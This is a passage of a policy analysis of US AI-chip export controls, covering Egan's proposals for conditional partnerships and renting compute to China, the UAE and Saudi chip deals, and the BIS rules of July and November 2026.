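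To make the conditions easier to accept, Egan would offer partners more than chips:

- **Finance.** The Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment agency, had a $60 billion limit and had used close to $50 billion when she wrote. She wanted Congress to raise the limit, make AI a priority and relax the ban on work in high-income countries, a ban that covered four of her six. The Export-Import Bank, with $135 billion in financing authority, could support American exporters.
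- **Applications.** AI companies chasing the frontier have little reason to tailor a model that will soon be obsolete. Egan would subsidise uses in medicine, farming and industry, and give computing credits to universities, governments and charities abroad, so that fewer countries feel they need a frontier cluster.
- **Privacy technology.** With confidential computing, a protected part of the processor keeps a customer's data hidden even from the cloud company that owns the machine.
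- **Common standards.** Egan would work through bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization on rules for data-centre security, so that the conditions look less like American dictation.

The privacy proposal addresses fears of spying but does little for a government that fears losing access to chips, because encryption does not guarantee that Washington will approve future shipments. It also makes it harder for cloud providers to detect forbidden training runs, since they cannot see their customers' work. Remote attestation might help, but Egan does not explain how it would work alongside the privacy proposal.

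### The Carnegie objection

In May 2025, two months before Egan published, Carnegie's analysts warned against replacing the diffusion rule with a series of bilateral deals. They expected officials to face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licence decisions without enough staff to handle them. They predicted that Washington would either allow exports in return for trivial concessions or accidentally halt them by creating a backlog. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Carnegie preferred a revised tier system that treated India, Israel and Poland better and gave countries a clear way to move up.

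Six partners are easier to manage than dozens, and Egan also wants BIS to hire more export-control and engagement specialists. The agency's licensing workload had doubled in ten years, and it was using computer systems from the early 2000s. But extra staff would help more with the logjam than with the lopsided deals, because even a well-staffed agency can trade chips for soybean purchases if the president wants it to. The first large test was also slow. Another Carnegie analysis (2025) described the Middle East policy that December as "a big announcement followed by a slow drip of exports".

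Egan does not say what should happen to the hundred or so countries that are not on the short list. If they need licences, the caseload comes back, but if they don't, as with India and Brazil after the rescission, smugglers can use them and Washington has nothing to offer them that they cannot already buy. Egan says the United States has leverage because nobody else can supply comparable chips at scale, but that only helps a negotiator who can threaten to withhold them. Carnegie's tiers would at least give every country a default and something to gain by negotiating.

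Brazil lost that freedom in November 2026, when BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion. Carnegie had predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push smugglers towards places such as India or Latin America. The listing fits that prediction but does not prove that anyone has smuggled chips through Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that BIS did not explain its choice, and suggests that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém.

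The requirement gives Washington the leverage that Egan's strategy lacked, but without an accompanying deal it looks much like the unilateral restriction she criticised. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio à China*, reports that it could affect private data centres and a supercomputer that the Brazilian government wants to buy. That government already talks about technological sovereignty, and it will probably notice that the burden falls on local and other foreign buyers while American companies are exempt.

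### Renting to China

Egan takes a harder line on China, but she does not propose cutting off its access to American chips completely. In August 2025 she and Lennart Heim of RAND published *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. President Trump had just announced that Nvidia could sell China its H20, a chip designed for that market, and pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Egan and Heim would instead let Chinese customers rent access to chips through American cloud companies. The provider could end access at any time and check customers for military ties, and each renewal would be a chance to bargain. Nvidia would still sell the chips, and the cloud companies would earn rent from them.

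In January 2026 the US government instead opened sales of the H200 to China for a 25 per cent fee. The chip was far better than anything China could make in quantity. Egan and James Sanders estimate in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the rule's cap would allow sales of almost 900,000 chips, more than twice what they expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, perhaps 85 per cent of them to American customers, and China could buy up to half that American total, or 850,000. A comparable AMD chip makes up the rest. Actual sales could be lower, because Beijing had reportedly told customs agents to keep H200s out.

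Egan and Sanders also consider the rule's safeguards almost unenforceable. Chip factories and memory makers had already sold everything they could produce, so exporters could hardly promise that Chinese orders wouldn't take capacity from American ones. They also don't expect Chinese cloud companies to screen remote users if the Communist Party doesn't want them to.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the opposing case that denying China American chips will speed up its own chipmaking. The H200 decision offers some evidence for Egan's side, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the sales do not seem to have altered China's push for a domestic industry. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, would judge exports by whether total American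 compute stays ahead. Egan and Sanders concede that the American lead would widen if exports stayed fixed while American compute kept tripling each year, but they doubt exports would stay fixed, because the administration can approve more at any time.

Renting compute to Chinese companies can be consistent with Egan's wish to stop them using frontier compute in Brazil, as long as an American provider checks each customer and limits how much it can use. Her worry about Brazil concerns large clusters whose operators may have neither the duty nor the desire to vet customers. The rental proposal still has weaknesses. A customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained. Screening for military ties is also difficult because, as Egan and Sanders note, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared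 state ownership. An American cloud company would be more willing than Alibaba to turn such firms away, but it would have the same trouble recognising them.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that China could already be adding more than 60 per cent to its AI compute by renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity. Rental on that scale would undo much of what Egan wants chip controls to achieve, so her proposal needs a cap on total use as well as checks on each customer.

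The November 2026 rule does not prevent such an arrangement, because it regulates chip exports and the chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government authority over the cloud service itself. The House has passed a revised version, but industry groups and foreign governments oppose such broad authority, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

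## The Gulf deals: conditions sought and conditions obtained

In May 2025, as it abandoned the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries, which were among Egan's six, stood to receive enormous numbers of chips, but nobody had published the security conditions. Egan supported the partnerships but thought their value depended on those conditions.

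### What the two countries were promised

According to Egan, the reported terms of the Emirati agreement include a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where builders were already breaking ground on the first gigawatt. The country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, and possibly until 2030. A fifth of them would go to G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. G42 would have to match every data centre it built at home with an equivalent one in the United States. G42's share alone, 100,000 chips a year, was twice the diffusion rule's default limit for a middle-tier country over three years.

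Saudi Arabia got several company deals instead of one national quota. Humain, an AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched just before President Trump arrived, signed agreements with Nvidia and AMD for 500 megawatts of compute from each. Its chief executive wanted to reach 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre firm, announced a $20 billion partnership with the American server maker Super Micro.

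Washington had already tried attaching conditions to chip exports to the Emirates. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and in December the Biden administration approved chip exports to a Microsoft-run data centre in the Emirates. In return, G42 agreed to give up its Chinese partnerships and technology. It reportedly transferred its Chinese investments to another fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the Emirates' national security adviser. If the report is right, G42 could satisfy the condition while Tahnoon kept control of the investments, though this does not mean that Chinese equipment stayed in G42's data centres.

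Egan writes that Saudi Arabia has not made "any pretense" of divesting. Huawei is its main supplier of 5G equipment, and Saudi trade with China grew from $67 billion in 2020 to $107 billion in 2023.

### Egan's two fears

Egan's first fear is that the Gulf states could overtake the United States in compute. They have money and cheap energy, and their rulers can override planning rules that hold up American projects for years. The Emirates took an average of eight years and nine months to build a nuclear reactor, compared with ten years and five months in the United States. Egan wants the largest data centres to stay in America because they are the most likely places for dangerous new capabilities to appear first. If the Emirates had enough compute to do without American partners, Washington would also lose its influence over how they used it.

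Her second fear is that China will use the Gulf's chips. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, she said that inspections and perhaps location tracking could manage smuggling "pretty well", but she found remote access "more concerning".

A Chinese customer could rent computing power through a shell company. Egan cites the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million advanced chips that the Chinese company Huawei had ordered through a shell company. If TSMC could miss this among its own orders, a cloud provider with thousands of customers could miss it too. At the time of the interview, Egan said, even cloud companies in the United States had no legal duty to investigate their customers in depth, and Washington would find it even harder to supervise such checks abroad.

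She therefore wants know-your-customer checks that are more than "an on-paper regime". Her report also asks for physical security and cybersecurity, mainly to protect the models and other intellectual property inside the data centres. She thought adequate safeguards would be "very difficult but not impossible" to design and enforce, and would need a lot of US government resources.

Egan would not make democracy a condition, because the governments concerned would never sign. She also sees a use for Emirati money in poorer countries, where American companies are wary of expensive, long-term projects. G42 and Microsoft, for example, had agreed to build a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. She argues that with enough American ownership, such projects could spread compute in Africa and still keep Chinese users out.

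David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily deal with diversion, Georgia Adamson of CSIS told The Cipher Brief. Egan largely agrees about smuggling, but not about remote access. Adamson had visited an Emirati data centre and thought its controls were "robust" in many ways. She said many such sites bar Chinese nationals, though that does not keep out remote customers.

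### Did the Gulf have to accept conditions?

Critics say that security conditions could push the Gulf states towards Chinese suppliers. Egan answers that China cannot meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone the Gulf's, and that some analysts put it at least four years behind the United States in hardware. The Emirates may dislike the conditions, but accepting them is probably their only practical way to get the chips.

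She is right about supply. Her later estimate with James Sanders implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than 450,000 AI chips in 2026. The Emirati agreement alone was for 500,000 a year, so China's entire output would not have filled it.

A supplier with no competitors gets the conditions it insists on, but Washington also wanted other things, including investment. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly approved the first chip sales only after pressing the Emirates to honour their investment pledges. In this case the department used its leverage to seek money, the kind of trade that Carnegie's analysts had warned one-off deals would invite.

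The Emirates had leverage of their own. The Commerce Department puts their investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and they supported Washington in its war with Iran. Just Security also reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The purchase came before the chip approvals, but the timing alone does not show that it led to them.

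### The licences of November 2025

Biden-era rules still required a licence for every sale of AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so exports did not begin immediately. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain. G42 had been seeking 100,000 a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years.

The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That phrase covers two of the things Egan wanted, but it doesn't specify how often the companies had to report, who could inspect the sites, or whether the chips needed location verification. Just Security identifies one important condition, that export licences had limited China's ability to use Emirati data centres remotely. Egan ranked such remote use as the greatest danger, and in 2025 licences were the government's main way of dealing with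 it.

This was as close as Washington came to the policy she had proposed. It released a modest number of chips to a named buyer on stated conditions, and could have made the next batch depend on how the buyer behaved. The process was also slow. Officials disagreed among themselves, and the State Department hinted that it still had doubts about sending sensitive technology to the Emirates, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. By July 2026 only a "first batch" of unspecified size had reached G42. Humain had received at least some of its chips in December 2025.

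### The rule of July 2026

The Commerce Department then changed the Emirates' legal status. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July. It takes the country off two lists that restrict exports over concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and puts it in the group that includes America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia.

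Commentators disagree about what this did to the controls on AI chips. Just Security writes that the department "lifted restrictions" on exporting them to the Emirates and that G42 can now buy millions without the earlier security conditions. Law firms describe a narrower change. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says in its headline that access to AI chips is limited to approved entities. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes press reports that such hardware no longer needs a licence. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) advises that the benefit depends on the item, its user and its use, among other things.

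The text of the rule bears out the law firms on the country as a whole. AI chips going to the Emirates still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **Two Emirati companies**, G42 and its cloud business Core42.
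- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Any other company needs a licence or a place on the list. The Commerce Secretary decides on each application to join the list within 30 days. BIS also says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

Just Security is right about G42, however, and G42 is the company that matters most here. BIS normally attaches its conditions to licences, but exporters can send G42 AI chips without one. The rule does not replace those conditions with any security standard, reporting duty or right of inspection for companies on the list. It also does not cap the number of chips, so the United States loses a direct way to keep the Gulf's compute below its own. BIS estimated that the whole change would save exporters about 50 licence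 applications, 25 hours of work and $950 a year.

Sending the chips on to China without permission is still illegal, and BIS still keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. The rule also describes G42's access as consistent with the May 2025 agreement between the two governments, which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said contained "strong security guarantees". The details were not public when Egan published her report two months later. Even if the guarantees are strong, Washington would rely on the Emirati government to enforce them against a company whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser.

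The rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. Their present approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. American ownership would give Washington more oversight, but the rule does not define a US company, and new shareholders would not check who is renting the chips.

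Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade as the Emirates, so Humain still needs licences, and BIS can still attach conditions to them. According to Just Security, Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states are likely to ask for the Emirates' terms. If they succeed, Washington will give up its easiest way of imposing conditions on those countries too.

### Does the remote-access rule reach Abu Dhabi?

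For four months after the July rule, G42 could receive new chips without a licence, and American export controls still did not prohibit renting them to Chinese companies. The requirement that "all end users" be on the approved list probably did not prevent such rentals, because BIS's old opinion on cloud computing still applied.

The November 2026 rule almost certainly closes this gap, although neither rule explains how the two interact. The July rule says that a place on the approved list "does not overcome" the controls in part 744 of the export regulations, which concern who the buyer is and how they will use a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security put its new remote-access control in part 744 and applied it to data centres "wherever located". An exporter who knows that G42 will supply a significant volume of compute to a Chinese-headquartered company therefore needs a licence,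 even though G42 is on the list.

As Morrison Foerster notes, the control also covers later changes of use, so G42 cannot accept the chips and then find Chinese customers. A site with 35,000 Blackwells could exceed the threshold by renting out a small part of its capacity.

Washington has restored a legal limit on the danger that worried Egan most, and the limit now applies everywhere instead of depending on the terms of one licence. Enforcement still relies on G42 and its suppliers to find out who the customers are. The November rule's main provisions set no standards for guarding data centres or protecting the models inside them, and the rule abolishes the diffusion rule's export category for model weights. Location checks could return through the Chip Security Act, because the House committee's version covers exported AI chips generally and has no exception for approved Emirati companies.

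G42 is still in a better position than data-centre companies in Brazil or Malaysia, which need a licence whoever their customers are. If G42 becomes a US company by moving its headquarters to America, it should qualify for the American exemption in those countries too.

### Five gigawatts, 35,000 chips and a war

The Emirates are a long way from overtaking anyone. Just Security says that 35,000 Blackwell chips are enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, a five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million. Even if the Emirates received the full 500,000 chips a year, filling it would take three and a half years. The chips that the Commerce Department licensed for G42 in November 2025 would fill 2 per cent of the campus, or a tenth of its first gigawatt, and by July 2026 G42 had received only some of them. These figures leave out any chips that American companies, which were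 supposed to get four-fifths of the total, imported for their own data centres in the Emirates.

Licensing accounts for part of the shortfall, and the war with Iran has since made the data centres harder to build and run. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain early in the conflict, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026. They were still offline in July, when a ceasefire collapsed and missiles struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate UAE, the Emirates' best-known data-centre project, but satellite images suggested that construction there was continuing.

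The war has eroded the speed advantage that Egan feared. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States, according to a model that two of the Just Security article's writers had published. A six-month delay would put the Emirates four months behind. If construction costs, excluding computing equipment, also rose by 10 per cent and war insurance cost 0.5 per cent of the investment each year, the model gives a lower return in the Emirates than in the United States. The delay and added costs are assumptions, and a lasting peace would change them.

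Demand may also be weaker than the announcements of 2025 implied. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to talk more about applying AI than about training new models, and the Emirati AI minister said his country would not build "blindly" ahead of demand. MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral.

Egan's fear is still reasonable over a longer period, because the July rule lets G42 buy as many chips as it can afford and power once the fighting stops. But for now, Iranian missiles and slow licensing have probably done more than any agreed safeguard to keep Gulf compute below America's. Her list of safeguards included physical security to protect the intellectual property inside the data centres, but the war has shown that the buildings also need protection from missiles.
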